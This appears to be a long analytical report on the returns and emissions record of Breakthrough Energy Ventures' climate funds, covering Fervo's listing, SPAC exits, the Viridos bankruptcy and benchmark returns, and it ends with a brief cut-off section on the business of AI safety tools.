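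EconoTimes' *Fervo Energy Company Declares First Cape Station Unit Operational* (2026) reported that the shares closed 26.1% higher on 9 November, the first trading day after the lock-up. Shares usually fall when early investors become free to sell. Fervo had also announced that the first of Cape Station's three initial units had been running commercially since 30 September, ahead of the date in its contract, and that it expected the other two by the start of January. A working unit reduces the risk that the plant would never open, but it does not show whether Morpheus is right about how long the heat and water will last.

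*Fervo Energy* (2026), a German market report from early December, said that the shares had halved since the listing. If that fall is measured from the offer price, the shares would be worth about $13.50 each and BEV's stake about $190 million.

### Whether BEV has sold

BEV does not appear to have announced any sale of its Fervo shares. It could also have distributed them to its limited partners, who would then decide when to sell. The lock-up agreements allowed such distributions before November, under certain conditions. A fund normally records distributed shares at their market price around the day of the distribution. If the original fund had distributed its shares at $13.50, it would have recorded about $155 million as returned, regardless of what its investors later got for them.

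Outsiders might not learn of a sale quickly. American rules require investors with more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to report their holdings publicly. BEV had 5.1% based on the prospectus figures, but this fell to 4.9% when the banks bought extra shares. Directors, and investors with more than 10%, must report individual trades within days, but BEV's stake is well below 10%.

BEV could probably sell its Fervo shares as fast as the market would allow. Stricter limits apply to a company's "affiliates", meaning investors who control it or share control of it, but BEV has only 2.4% of the votes at Fervo, so it is unlikely to count as one. If it did, it could sell about 2.9 million shares every three months, or the average weekly trading volume if that was higher. At 2.9 million shares a quarter, BEV would need five quarters to sell everything.

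### What timing does to the result

Select's investment shows how sensitive an IRR is to the choice of date. At the offer price, its two purchases had earned an IRR of more than 200%, because much of the money had been invested for only five months. At the price on 21 October, the IRR was between 2% and 3%. The multiple also fell sharply, from 2.8 to 1.0, but a multiple does not annualise a gain made over a few months.

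Fervo's listing does not show that BEV needed a twenty-year term to get an exit. The listing came a little over nine years after BEV's launch, so an ordinary ten-year fund that had backed Fervo at the same time would also have reached the listing within its term.

BEV I's longer term became useful afterwards because it lets the fund wait to sell. A ten-year fund that opened in December 2016 would have had about a month between the end of the lock-up and the end of its term. Its managers would have had to sell at about half the offer price, just as the first plant was starting up, unless its limited partners agreed to an extension or took the shares themselves.

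Holding the shares pays only if the price recovers fairly soon. Suppose they are at $13.50 and will eventually return to $27. If that takes two years, holding them earns 41% a year. If it takes ten, it earns 7.2%, about what the limited partners might have made in the stock market with less risk. And if Morpheus is right about the wells, the shares may never recover. BEV's managers know more about geothermal engineering than most shareholders do, which might justify holding for a while. But now that Fervo is public, it no longer needs BEV to be the patient investor, because anyone can buy the shares and wait.

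### Mergers with listed shell companies

BEV's earlier listings came instead through mergers with special purpose acquisition companies, or SPACs, a route many young companies took to the stock market in 2020 and 2021. A SPAC is a shell company that raises cash by selling its own shares, usually at $10 each, and then has about two years to find a private company to merge with. The private company's owners exchange their shares for shares in the merged company, at a value they negotiate with the people who set up the SPAC.

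A SPAC merger tests the price less thoroughly than an ordinary listing. Fervo's banks sounded out many investors and raised the price when demand was strong. A SPAC's founders negotiate on their own behalf and usually lose their investment if they fail to complete a merger, so they have a reason to accept a high valuation for a mediocre company. The SPAC's other shareholders can ask for their $10 back if they dislike the deal, but people who buy the shares later don't have that protection.

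QuantumScape, which BEV had backed since its early days, was developing a solid-state battery for electric cars and had no revenue when it merged with a SPAC called Kensington Capital in November 2020. Its shares rose above $130 within a month, fell to about $22 by the end of 2021 and were below $6 a year later.

Suppose an early investor had paid the equivalent of $5 a share at the end of 2018. The result would have depended almost entirely on the date of sale:

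| Date of sale | Share price | Multiple | IRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late December 2020 | about $130 | 26 | 410% |
| End of 2021 | about $22 | 4.4 | 64% |
| End of 2022 | about $5.70 | 1.1 | 3% |

BEV probably could not have sold at the price in the first row. Early backers are usually also subject to a lock-up after a SPAC merger, often of about six months, and six months after QuantumScape's merger its shares were below $30. An estimate of BEV's profit based on the peak price would therefore be far too high.

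ESS Tech, another BEV company, makes batteries for electricity grids that store energy in an iron solution. It merged with the SPAC ACON S2 in October 2021, near the end of the boom. Its shares fell from about $11 at the end of that year to $2.40 a year later and just over $1 at the end of 2023, so an investor who held on for a better price lost most of the stake's value.

In August 2024 ESS Tech carried out its own reverse split, exchanging every fifteen old shares for one new share. A later price of $6 is therefore equivalent to 40 cents before the split. That is a loss of 96% from the SPAC's original $10, though comparing the unadjusted prices would give only 40%.

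BEV does not appear to have published what it has received from either company. Both listings count as exits in that they gave BEV tradable shares, but they are weak evidence of how much cash BEV's investors got. QuantumScape could have been an excellent or a poor investment for BEV, depending on when BEV sold its shares.

Fervo's shares also fell sharply, despite its ordinary listing. They lost about 73% from their first close in just over five months, while QuantumScape's lost about 83% between their peak and the end of 2021. The more important difference may be that Fervo had a power station running within five months of its listing, whereas QuantumScape went public several years before it could expect to sell batteries in any quantity.

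### Selling the whole company

A sale to a larger company can avoid the problem of timing, because the buyer often pays cash for every share at an agreed price. However, the money may be divided very unevenly. For example, under Fervo's rules from before its listing, investors in the latest round, Series E, would have been paid first in a sale, once the company had paid its debts. They could take back what they had paid or take what their shares would be worth as ordinary shares, whichever was greater. Series D came next on the same terms, followed by Series A, B and C together.

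If Fervo's plant had run into serious trouble in early 2026 and a buyer had offered $500 million after debts, Series E investors would have recovered all of the $462 million they had put in. Series D investors, who were owed $381 million, would have received the remaining $38 million, or 10 cents on the dollar. Earlier investors would have received nothing.

In this sale, BEV's Select fund would have recovered all of the $17.5 million it put into Series E and about $750,000 of its $7.5 million in Series D, or roughly $18 million out of $25 million. BEV's original fund, which had backed Fervo when it was riskiest, would have lost its entire investment in the company. The two funds may have different investors, so BEV's managers could have faced a conflict of interest over whether to accept the offer.

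Until December 2027, the Series E investors as a group could block any sale that paid them less than 1.5 times what they had invested. In the example, they would have received only their money back, so they could have blocked the sale and held out for more.

All these rights ended with the listing, when every preferred share became an ordinary one. The original fund clearly gained, because its shares had ranked last and now ranked equally with everyone else's. Select gave up its protection in exchange for shares it could eventually trade. That was a very good deal at a share price of $27, but at $10 it was a poor one for the shares bought in December 2025, which had cost $11.36 each.

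A sale of Fervo is still possible. Devon Energy, an oil and gas producer with the drilling experience to use Fervo's technology, was the largest shareholder after the offering, with 13% of the Class A shares. But Latimer and his co-founder Jack Norbeck had about 53% of the votes after the offering, because their shares carry 40 votes each. BEV therefore cannot make Fervo accept an offer for the whole company, though it can sell its own stake whenever it finds buyers.

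## Failures, rescues and write-downs

While Fervo was private, each funding round set a new price for BEV's shares in the company. A struggling company may run out of money before it can raise another round, so its investors have to estimate what their stake is worth.

### How a fund values a failing company

American accounting rules require investment funds to carry each holding at fair value, the price it would fetch in an orderly sale on the reporting date. Managers usually update these values every quarter, and auditors check them once a year. BEV must therefore write down a company whose fair value has fallen, even if the fund's long term allows it to wait ten years for a recovery.

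After a funding round, managers normally start from the price new investors paid when valuing the fund's shares. They should lower that value when an event would make a buyer pay less, such as a missed technical target or a failed attempt to raise money. If the company goes bankrupt owing more than it owns, its shares are usually worthless and the fund writes them off.

Suppose a fund pays $10 million for a fifth of a company, and the company's pilot plant then produces half of what its engineers had promised. The managers now see a 10% chance of selling the company for $200 million in five years, a 30% chance of getting $30 million and a 60% chance of getting nothing. The average outcome is $29 million. A buyer who wanted a 25% annual return would pay $9.5 million for the whole company today, so the fund's fifth is worth $1.9 million. If the managers instead put the chance of the $200 million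 sale at 20% and the chance of getting nothing at 50%, the stake is worth $3.2 million. An auditor could accept either figure, because nobody can measure those chances.

Managers often have reasons to prefer the higher valuation. They may be raising their next fund, and many funds base their later fees on the amount invested in companies they have not yet written off. BEV does not appear to have published its valuation policy, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly it recognises losses.

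Private funds send their valuations to limited partners, who usually have to keep them confidential. Many failed start-ups close without going to court. Others sell themselves for an undisclosed price, and outsiders can mistake the sale for a success. In its 2026 letter to investors, Breakthrough Energy warns that "not every company will succeed" and praises eight companies by name, but mentions no closures or write-downs. A November 2024 copy of Breakthrough Energy Ventures' *The BEV Portfolio* still described the food company Motif FoodWorks as a going concern, two months after Motif had told its staff it was closing. Bankruptcy records reveal much more, and good ones are available for one BEV company, Viridos.

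### Viridos, from ExxonMobil to the bankruptcy court

Viridos engineered algae to produce oil for jet fuel and diesel. The geneticist Craig Venter founded the company in 2005 as Synthetic Genomics, and ExxonMobil was its partner for 14 years. ExxonMobil spent more than $350 million on algae fuel research before it left, according to an AI-assisted account by the bankruptcy research site ElevenFlo that draws on the court filings. ExxonMobil said algae had not reached the commercial scale it required.

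BEV II stepped in almost immediately, leading a $25 million round in March 2023 that Chevron and United Airlines joined. In its announcement, *Breakthrough Energy Ventures Leads $25M Series A*, Viridos said the money would pay for research to make the algae productive enough for commercial use. Carmichael Roberts of BEV said the science put Viridos in a position to "crack the code" on the barriers to scale. Gas Outlook's *ExxonMobil algae biofuel exit does not deter investors* reported that critics thought algae fuel was still far from commercial reality.

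ExxonMobil's departure was a bad sign, but it reflected more than doubts about the science. The company was moving towards hydrogen and carbon capture, where new American subsidies made quicker returns likely.

Viridos had made technical progress. In a summary for the US Energy Department, Viridos (2023) described growing its algae in outdoor ponds on seven acres in California. Its best warm-season run in 2022 produced 9 grams of oil per square metre per day, which the company equated to 5 to 7 tons per acre per year. Producing 9 grams every day for a year would yield about 13 tons per acre, so the company's yearly estimate evidently assumes a much lower average.

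Making and burning a ton of ordinary jet fuel releases about 3.8 tons of greenhouse gases, and Viridos expected its fuel to cut this by 70%. To reach the half-gigaton threshold, it would have to replace nearly 190 million tons of jet fuel a year. At 6 tons of oil an acre, the ponds would cover about 31 million acres, nearly the area of England, even if every ton of oil became a ton of fuel.

By July 2024, sixteen months after the round, Viridos was borrowing from BEV II. The first loan was for $2 million, secured on the company's assets. On 14 April 2025 Viridos filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware, according to Stretto, the firm that handled creditors' claims. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. Viridos then owed BEV II $2.25 million and had about $3 million in unsecured debts, including unpaid rent.

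BEV II agreed to lend Viridos up to $6.5 million at 12% interest during the bankruptcy. Only $4.25 million of this was new money. The other $2.25 million equals what Viridos already owed, so it presumably replaced the old loan. That would have improved BEV II's position, because a loan made during a bankruptcy normally ranks ahead of older debts.

BEV II also made the opening bid for the company's assets. A notice on 12 May invited rival offers. ExxonMobil filed a limited objection two weeks before the court approved the sale to BEV II on 17 June. BEV II used a credit bid, meaning it gave up $5.95 million of what Viridos owed it instead of paying a cash price. It also took over certain liabilities and covered overdue payments on contracts.

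BEV II was a shareholder, the main lender and the buyer, so it had a conflict of interest. A low price suited it as a buyer but could leave less for other creditors. The auction was meant to protect them, but rivals had only about five weeks to study the technology and would have needed cash to compete with a lender that could bid the debt it was owed. Nobody appears to have made a better offer, and the price was less than 2% of what ExxonMobil had spent on algae research.

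### Patience or refusal to accept a loss?

BEV II almost certainly lost what it paid for its Viridos shares. It should have written them down sharply by July 2024, when Viridos needed a secured loan, and to almost nothing by the time Viridos filed for bankruptcy. The technology BEV II bought is a new asset that the fund has to value separately, so the purchase did not reverse the loss on the shares.

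BEV II supplied the extra money as loans against the company's assets and let the company go to court. This suggests that it was not simply avoiding a loss, because managers who wanted to hide one would be more likely to buy new shares at the old price, which would keep the company running and its valuation unchanged. The loans came to at most $6.5 million, or about half a percent of the $1.25 billion fund.

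The case for lending the last $4.25 million depends on what the technology might earn, not on what BEV II had already lost. Suppose the technology had a 5% chance of being worth $200 million in ten years and would otherwise be worth nothing. The average outcome would be $10 million, which is worth $2.5 million today to an investor who wants 15% a year and $4.6 million to one who accepts 8%. A patient fund could therefore make the loan when an ordinary fund should refuse, although paying for more research would quickly use up the advantage. Protecting its earlier loan gave BEV II another reason to lend.

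There is little sign that BEV has used the technology since, and it does not appear to have announced a licence, a new company or further research based on the algae. ElevenFlo reports that the court dismissed the case in November 2025 and allowed Viridos to dissolve. Patent Leaderboard's *Eric R. Moellering* still lists Viridos on two patents for high-oil algae granted in August and September 2025, after the court had approved the sale. Patent records often lag behind a change of ownership, so this is weak evidence of who controls them.

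The purchase therefore looks more like salvage than patient investment, because holding patents does not support a company through years of development. Someone could still use the technology. Coca (2026), in *Why Algae Hasn’t Displaced Corn for Biofuels—Yet*, reports renewed interest in algae fuel, and the British start-up HutanBio plans a one-hectare commercial demonstration in Oman in 2027. But HutanBio's work has taken more than a decade, and few algae projects have got past the pilot stage because growing, harvesting and drying the algae costs too much.

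### Other closures among BEV's companies

Motif FoodWorks raised far more than Viridos did in its BEV-led round. It developed ingredients for plant-based food, including a protein that gives meat substitutes a meaty taste. BEV led its $90 million Series A, according to VegNews' *Jeff Bezos, Bill Gates, and Richard Branson Lead $90 Million Investment*. According to Motif FoodWorks, a Canadian pension fund and funds managed by BlackRock led a $226 million round in 2021, and BEV also took part.

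Motif FoodWorks, which had raised $345 million in five years, told staff in September 2024 that it was closing, according to AgFunderNews' *Boston-based foodtech startup Motif FoodWorks is closing down* (2024). Days earlier it had settled a patent dispute with Impossible Foods, a much better-known maker of plant-based meat. Each side paid its own legal costs, and Motif sold its meaty-protein business to Impossible. The dispute had also put off customers, who were afraid to buy ingredients from a company that a large competitor was suing, according to Food Processing's *Motif FoodWorks Closing After Lawsuit From Impossible Foods* (2024).

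A venture investor quoted in Green Queen's *Days After Settling Impossible Foods Lawsuit* also blamed falling sales of meat substitutes and falling investment in them after 2021. These explanations are plausible but come from outsiders. AgFunderNews noted that Motif had still not commented publicly when its laboratory equipment went to auction.

A third BEV company, the battery maker ESS Tech, filed for liquidation and laid off its remaining staff in November 2026, according to Focal News' *ESS Tech, Wilsonville battery maker once valued at $1B, files Chapter 7* (2026).

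Without a list of write-downs from BEV, the three known closures among its more than 130 companies are a minimum, and the true number is probably higher. Three would be a very good record. At the 64% write-off rate in Barrot's sample, about 83 of the companies would eventually fail, though many are still too young to expect that many failures yet.

### Gates's own investments: Ambri and Modern Hydrogen

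People sometimes count the failures of two other companies, Ambri and Modern Hydrogen, against BEV because Bill Gates backed them. Neither appears in BEV's November 2024 portfolio list or in another version from BEV. The list still included Motif, which had failed, and Modern Hydrogen was still operating at the time, so BEV had not simply removed failures from it.

Ambri made liquid metal batteries for electricity grids. It was founded in 2010, six years before BEV, with seed money from Gates. It raised about $223 million in total, Kanner-Mascolo reports in the Worcester Business Journal, but could not complete a funding round in autumn 2023 and filed for bankruptcy in May 2024. A group of existing investors then bought its assets. The group included funds managed by Gates Frontier, which invests Gates's personal money.

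Ambri announced in October, apparently of 2025, that it was closing because it could not raise enough money to build a factory and deliver batteries to customers. Like BEV II at Viridos, its investors had bought the technology out of bankruptcy, but they had not found the much larger sum it needed next.

Modern Hydrogen developed equipment that splits natural gas into hydrogen and solid carbon. It raised $125 million over a decade and laid off most of its staff in October 2025, according to GeekWire. The article names Gates and seven other backers, but not BEV. The company had completed two pilot projects with utilities and was about to finish its first commercial unit. It told suppliers that its "funding situation" had changed, but did not explain why. The American government had cut support for hydrogen that year, which may have discouraged investors.

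### What more time could have cured

The five companies failed for different reasons, and the last column of this table is a judgement based on the limited public evidence:

| Company | Whose investment | Apparent causes | Would more time have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viridos | BEV | oil yields too low, no new investors | possibly, with years of paid research |
| Motif FoodWorks | BEV | lawsuit, wary customers, shrinking market | probably not |
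| ESS Tech | BEV | sales far below forecasts | probably not |
| Ambri | Gates personally | unfinished battery cells, no money for a factory | only with much more money |
| Modern Hydrogen | Gates personally | loss of funding, perhaps linked to policy | possibly, if support returned |

Viridos's algae were improving but not yet good enough, which is the kind of problem BEV's twenty-year term is meant to solve. However, if the $25 million from 2023 was all Viridos had before it borrowed from BEV II, it was spending about $19 million a year. Ten more years at that rate would have cost about $190 million, or 15% of the whole fund, for a product that might still have carried a green premium.

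Waiting can also help a company survive a temporary loss of subsidies, since governments and their policies change. But it is expensive for a company with little revenue. Modern Hydrogen had about 80 employees a year before the layoffs. If each cost $200,000 a year, keeping them for three years would have cost $48 million, nearly twice what the company had raised in its last round. None of the three BEV companies is known to have closed because it lost a subsidy, although the federal government has cancelled awards to others.

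More time would probably have helped Motif less. The lawsuit was over by the time Motif closed, but the company had sold the disputed business and its market had shrunk. Its investors could have kept paying staff in the hope that demand for meat substitutes would recover, but there was no obvious reason to expect a recovery soon.

Ambri's investors had already waited nearly fifteen years, longer than most venture funds last. Ambri said in its bankruptcy filing that the failed funding round would have paid for further work on the battery cells and for manufacturing, so the company still had technical problems to solve. More time would have helped only if someone had also paid for that work and then for the factory.

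## What the whole portfolio has returned in money and emissions

BEV does not appear to have published an IRR, a multiple or the total cash it has paid to investors. In Breakthrough Energy's 2026 letter, Guidero counts the companies and the money others have put into them, but does not value BEV's stakes. Fervo is the best-documented holding, but even at the close of its first day of trading, the original fund's shares in it were worth only about two-fifths of what investors had committed to the fund. Whether the fund makes money therefore depends mainly on companies that are not publicly traded.

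### Looking for a published return

Public pension funds and universities often disclose results for each fund they invest in, so they are the most likely source of an outside figure for returns. Preqin, which sells data on private funds, counts seven known investors in Breakthrough Energy Ventures' funds, including a public pension fund and an endowment, but shows their names only to subscribers. No pension fund or endowment appears to have published a return from BEV.

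The University of California probably never invested in BEV directly. It was the only institution among the 28 original investors in Gates's 2015 coalition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC joins Bill Gates’ clean-energy coalition with $1-billion investment* (2015), but joining did not oblige it to invest in BEV. The university's *Private Equity Investments as of June 30, 2024* covers every active commitment and does not list BEV, although a twenty-year fund from 2016 would still have been active. BEV is also missing from the named holdings of the university's endowment a year later.

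Two state-owned investors have put money into BEV's smaller funds. The European Investment Bank supplied half the money for BEV Europe, and Singapore's Temasek joined the Select fund, as The Edge Singapore reported in *Temasek to invest in new fund under Bill Gates-backed Breakthrough Energy Ventures*. These funds' results would be a poor guide to the original fund's, because BEV Europe is small and regional and Select invests in late-stage companies.

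The university's list does help in another way, because it shows how a fund's results can look before it has sold its holdings. The Engine, a venture firm that MIT launched to back slow, science-based companies, is a reasonable comparison for BEV. These are five of the university's results at the end of June 2024, after fees:

| Fund | First cash flow | Multiple | Cash returned per dollar paid in | IRR |
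|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Engine Fund I | 2017 | 2.19 | nothing | 20.8% |
| The Engine Fund II | 2020 | 0.95 | nothing | −3.0% |
| Khosla Ventures Seed | 2009 | 1.53 | 21 cents | 3.8% |
| Khosla Ventures IV | 2011 | 4.43 | $3.04 | 23.1% |
| Column Group II | 2014 | 2.37 | $1.88 | 778.5% |

The first Engine fund had an excellent IRR but had not paid out any money. By June 2025 the University of California's endowment valued its stake at an estimated $52 million, a quarter more than the value the whole university had reported for its stake a year earlier. The Column Group fund had an IRR of 778.5%, presumably because of a large early payout. Money growing at that rate would multiply almost 700 times in three years, but the fund had little more than doubled its investors' money in ten.

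The university warns that an IRR is an interim estimate until a partnership has sold all its holdings, which typically takes 10 to 14 years. For BEV's first fund, that could take until about 2036. If one of the fund's investors publishes its results before then, the cash returned will be more informative than the IRR.

### Why a private valuation is not a return

Much of BEV's remaining value probably lies in four private companies. Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building fusion machines, Form Energy makes batteries that can supply power for days, KoBold searches for minerals, and Redwood Materials recycles and reuses batteries. BEV entered at least two of them early. It joined Prelude Ventures, another climate investor, in a $9 million investment in Form, according to Fortune's *Breakthrough Energy Ventures invests in two energy storage startups* (2018). It also invested in Commonwealth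 Fusion's Series A round in June 2019, according to a list of fusion deals.

News of a large funding round often gives only the amount raised, but the company's valuation also depends on the share the investors received. Guidero and Toone reported that Redwood's latest round had reached $425 million by February 2026. That would value Redwood at $8.5 billion if the new investors received 5% of the company, or $4.25 billion if they received 10%.

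BEV's return also depends on how much of each company it owns, and it does not appear to have published the size of its stakes in these four. Suppose an early investor pays $9 million for 20% of a company and invests nothing more. Three later rounds each issue new shares equal to 20% of the enlarged company, which cuts the investor's share to about 10%. If the third round values the company at $4 billion, the stake is worth $410 million on paper, or 45 times its cost. If that round comes eight years after the investment, the IRR is 61%.

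Now suppose the company needs two more rounds on the same terms to build its factories, and a buyer pays $2 billion for it in year fourteen. The investor's share has fallen to 6.6% and brings in $131 million. That is still a very good return, at 14.6 times the money invested and an IRR of 21%, but it is less than a third of what the stake was worth on paper six years earlier. The example also assumes that the sale pays every share equally, which holders of older preferred shares cannot count on.

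For these reasons, high valuations for Commonwealth Fusion or KoBold would be good news about the companies but only weak evidence of what BEV's investors will receive. Commonwealth Fusion is an extreme case because its value depends on fusion power stations, which nobody has yet run commercially.

### What other clean-technology investors earned

Without BEV's own figures, we can still use other funds' clean-tech investments to judge what would count as a good result. Cambridge Associates' *Clean Tech Company Performance Statistics* covers 1,912 investments by 797 funds up to the end of 2025. The funds had invested $66 billion, received $72.1 billion back and still held stakes valued at $28.9 billion. The table groups the results by the year of a fund's first investment in a company. The last three columns cover only companies that funds backed at the seed, start-up or early stage, where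 BEV mostly invests.

| First investment | Invested, all stages | IRR, all stages | IRR, early stage | Multiple, early stage | Cash returned per dollar, early stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2004 | $1.6 billion | 28.5% | 5.8% | 1.5 | $1.50 |
| 2005–2009 | $19.8 billion | 3.7% | −3.2% | 0.7 | 60 cents |
| 2010–2014 | $12.2 billion | 6.6% | 8.9% | 1.7 | $1.50 |
| 2015–2019 | $20.8 billion | 16.3% | 11.0% | 1.5 | 80 cents |
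| 2020–2024 | $11.6 billion | 8.2% | 19.5% | 1.6 | 10 cents |
| All years | $66.0 billion | 9.0% | 3.4% | 1.3 | 70 cents |

All these figures are gross, meaning they measure what the companies earned for the funds before the managers took their fees and share of the profit. Cambridge Associates compared gross and net returns for 371 funds of various kinds and found a median gap of about 3.2 percentage points. At that gap, an early-stage IRR of 11% would leave the limited partners with roughly 7.8%. The gap could be wider at BEV if its investors pay fees for twenty years.

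BEV made its first investment in December 2017, so the rows for 2015–2019 and 2020–2024 apply. To beat its contemporaries, BEV would need a gross IRR above 11% on the companies it first backed by 2019 and above 19.5% on those it first backed in 2020–2024. The second target is much less firm than it looks, because funds had received only 10 cents in cash for each dollar they invested in the 2020–2024 group. Nearly all the remaining value is the managers' own estimate of what they still hold.

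Returns depend as much on the type of company as on the year. Since 2000, energy storage has earned a gross IRR of 28.9%, while biofuels have lost 9.6% a year and advanced materials 2.3%. BEV has invested in all three fields. A fair benchmark would weight each field by how much BEV invested in it. That benchmark would probably be lower than the early-stage average if BEV favoured new materials and fuels over software and storage.

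In the table, early-stage investments first made in 2005–2009 lost 3.2% a year, while those first made in 2015–2019 gained 11% a year. The sector's recovery can't simply be credited to BEV's design, because this improvement of about 14 percentage points spans hundreds of funds, most of which presumably had ordinary terms. The 11% is the right benchmark for BEV's own returns.

### "The inverse" of the power law

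BEV has given one public hint about how its results are distributed. In March 2023 its managing director Jim Cabot showed a slide headed "The Power Law", which said that 20% of a fund's investments will determine its success and that "to date Breakthrough Energy Ventures had seen the inverse".

Cabot most likely meant that about 80% of the companies were doing well and 20% were struggling. That would be an extraordinary success rate, since more than 90% of the clean-energy companies funded after 2007 in Gaddy's sample failed to return their investors' money. To reach a gross multiple of 3, a fund that invests equally in every company needs each success to return 15 times the money invested in it if a fifth of the companies earn everything, but only 3.75 times if four-fifths succeed.

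A less flattering reading is that BEV had no big winners yet. In that case most of its companies would have been worth somewhat more than BEV had paid, and none would have been worth enough to give the whole fund a good return. Both readings could be true, since a young portfolio usually looks like this. BEV had been investing for a little over five years, and a company that raised money in the boom of 2021 could survive until 2023 or 2024 without raising more. Until then a fund could value its stake at the last round's price.

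Cabot's next slide compared BEV with the US Energy Department's office for demonstration projects and included the line "failure risks are lower for BEV". He may have meant that BEV's companies fail less often. The claim is easier to defend if he meant only that BEV loses less money when a company fails, because a venture stake is much smaller than a grant for a full-sized plant.

Events since then fit an ordinary power law better. Motif, Viridos and ESS Tech all closed after Cabot's talk, while BEV's investment of perhaps 4% of the original fund in Fervo became shares worth 11% to 42% of that fund at different times in 2026. Three closures among more than 130 companies are too few to refute Cabot, but they suggest that 2023 was too early to tell. By 2026 BEV was using the conventional language of venture capital again, and Guidero told investors that "power-law outcomes require informed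 swings at ambitious problems".

BEV could settle the matter by publishing two numbers for each fund: the percentage of companies now worth less than BEV paid, and the percentage of the fund's total value that is in its most valuable fifth of companies. Neither number would reveal the value of any single company.

### Emissions so far

In a 2023 report, Breakthrough Energy wrote that it was still too early to measure how much its venture companies had cut emissions, individually or together. It promised to include the figures in later versions, and said that much of its "anecdotal evidence" showed the model was working. Guidero's 2026 letter contains no emissions figure.

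The delay was reasonable in 2023, when few of the companies had a plant. It is harder to justify now for the companies that have customers. CarbonCure could multiply the volume of concrete its customers have made by the cement saved per cubic metre, and Pivot Bio, which sells a substitute for some synthetic fertiliser, could make a similar estimate from its sales. These would be realised cuts in Project Frame's terms, and BEV could publish them without forecasting anything.

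A rough calculation suggests that the early emissions savings are likely to be small. A 100-megawatt geothermal plant that runs 90% of the time generates about 790 gigawatt-hours a year. If it replaces gas power that emits 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, it avoids about 315,000 tons a year. Avoiding half a gigaton a year would take nearly 1,600 such plants. Fervo's first commercial unit had been running for only two months by the start of December 2026, so it must have avoided only a small fraction of 315,000 tons by then.

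Industrial heat starts from an even smaller base. Rondo Energy began building a 100 megawatt-hour heat battery at a Covestro chemical site in Germany in early 2026. It will avoid about 8,000 tons of emissions a year if it runs on renewable electricity, discharges fully once a day, and replaces a gas boiler that emits 0.22 tons per megawatt-hour of heat. Avoiding half a gigaton a year would take about 62,000 such batteries.

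So after ten years, BEV's effect on the climate is still almost entirely a forecast, more so than its financial return. This doesn't mean the companies are failing, since first plants are always small next to a world market.

Even when a cut in emissions has been measured, someone has to decide which investors should get credit for it. BEV owns about 5% of Fervo's Class A shares. If it claimed the same percentage of the emissions cut, it would count about 16,000 of the 315,000 tons in the example. Catalyst financed Fervo's Utah plant and three of Rondo's batteries in Europe, and could claim some of the same tons. To avoid counting a ton twice, Breakthrough Energy would have to report BEV and Catalyst separately or divide the credit between them.

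### The pull of data centres

Several of BEV's companies have done well recently because AI needs so much electricity. In its April 2026 newsletter, Breakthrough Energy reported that Form Energy and Redwood had signed deals with Crusoe, which builds AI data centres. Form agreed to supply 12 gigawatt-hours of multi-day storage, and Redwood agreed to expand a system made of used batteries. In the same newsletter, Breakthrough Energy announced $421 million in financing for Fervo's Cape Station.

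On stage in New York in September, a reporter asked Gabriel Kra, a co-founder of Prelude Ventures, whether the listings of Fervo and the nuclear company X-energy reflected general enthusiasm for clean technology or just the big data-centre operators' desperation for steady, clean power. She writes in Heatmap News' *How AI Split Climate Tech in Two* (2026) that Kra found the distinction a little odd. He said that without those operators' spending the American economy would probably be stagnant or in recession, and that they were driving the largest change in electricity demand in about a century.

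Kra is right that every listing depends on the economy of its day, but the distinction still matters a lot for judging BEV. Nobody who designed the fund in 2016 could have planned on this demand, and an investor who bought into the same power companies two years before the boom would also have benefited. BEV can fairly say that a long term gives a fund more chances of encountering a lucky market, though the same is true of a bad one.

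The AI boom has not helped every company. Data-centre operators have a much less urgent need for low-carbon cement or steel, and no use for fertiliser or meat substitutes. ESS Tech made long-duration batteries for the grid, as Form does, but filed for liquidation seven months after Form's deal with Crusoe. Demand from AI seems to have raised the value of companies that could deliver, but done little for ESS Tech, whose sales were already far below forecast.

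It also complicates the emissions count. The geothermal plant in the example avoids 315,000 tons a year if the data centre would otherwise have run on gas, but it avoids nothing if the operator would not have built the data centre without it, because the plant then only supplies new demand. The deals that add most to BEV's returns may therefore help the climate less than their size suggests, at least until the same technology becomes cheap enough to replace existing fossil plants.

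### How to tell what patience added

In 2023, Cabot listed "What is patient capital?" as a topic under the heading of testing the venture model for climate technology. The answer is still unclear because BEV differs from other funds in several ways at once: it has a long term, an unusual number of scientists, a famous founder and rich investors with useful contacts. Investors with ordinary terms also backed Fervo, so the company did not depend on twenty-year money alone. Prelude invested alongside BEV in Form's early funding, which suggests the same about Form, though the shared deal doesn't show how long Prelude could wait.

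One could begin by separating BEV's results from the effect of the data-centre boom. These IRRs are invented:

| | Power and storage companies | Other climate companies |
|---|---|---|
| BEV | 18% | 5% |
| Ten-year funds investing in the same years | 15% | 3% |

Here BEV's power and storage companies beat its other holdings by 13 points, but ten-year funds had nearly the same advantage, so that gap comes from the market. BEV's own advantage over those funds is the 2 or 3 points between the rows. Even this would combine the effect of the twenty-year term with BEV's other differences, so a better test has to hold the company constant.

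Such a test is just becoming possible, because ordinary funds that opened when BEV did are reaching the end of their ten years, and some of them own shares in the same companies. Suppose one of these funds has to sell its stake in 2027 for $20 million, and BEV sells an identical stake in 2033 for $60 million. At 7% a year, the first fund's investors could have turned their $20 million into about $30 million by 2033, so waiting would have earned BEV's investors about $30 million more. If BEV had sold its stake for only $25 million, waiting would have cost them about $5 million.

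The comparison would have to include every company that either kind of fund held, even those that went bankrupt after 2027. Otherwise it would count the gains from waiting but not the losses. It would also have to allow for ten-year funds that run longer than ten years. Khosla Ventures' 2009 seed fund still held most of its value fifteen years later. If most ordinary funds can get extensions like that, the practical difference between their terms and BEV's is much smaller than ten years.

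This test would still leave out companies that exist only because BEV was willing to wait. No ten-year fund holds shares in them, so there is no earlier sale to compare with. BEV may know from founders which of its companies other investors turned down for being too slow. It could publish that group's results separately, including the failures. If those companies eventually did as well as the rest of the portfolio, the twenty-year term would have let BEV fund companies that ordinary funds were wrong to refuse.

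## AI safety tools as a business: buyers, costs and time to sale

The best returns of the first clean-energy boom came from software, which needs no factory. Most AI safety tools are software too, so their makers can often find users within a year or two and need far less money than a cement company. Customers who will pay for safety itself are harder to find, because most buyers want to stop hackers or satisfy regulators.

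### What the tools do and who pays for them

| Product | What it does | Who mainly pays today | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | looks for failures before release | companies building AI applications, large AI developers | Promptfoo, Irregular |
| Monitoring | watches AI systems while they run | companies that use AI agents | Fiddler, Geordie |
| Interpretability | examines how a model works inside | mostly investors, so far | Goodfire |
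| Protection | blocks attacks and data leaks | corporate security teams | Lakera |
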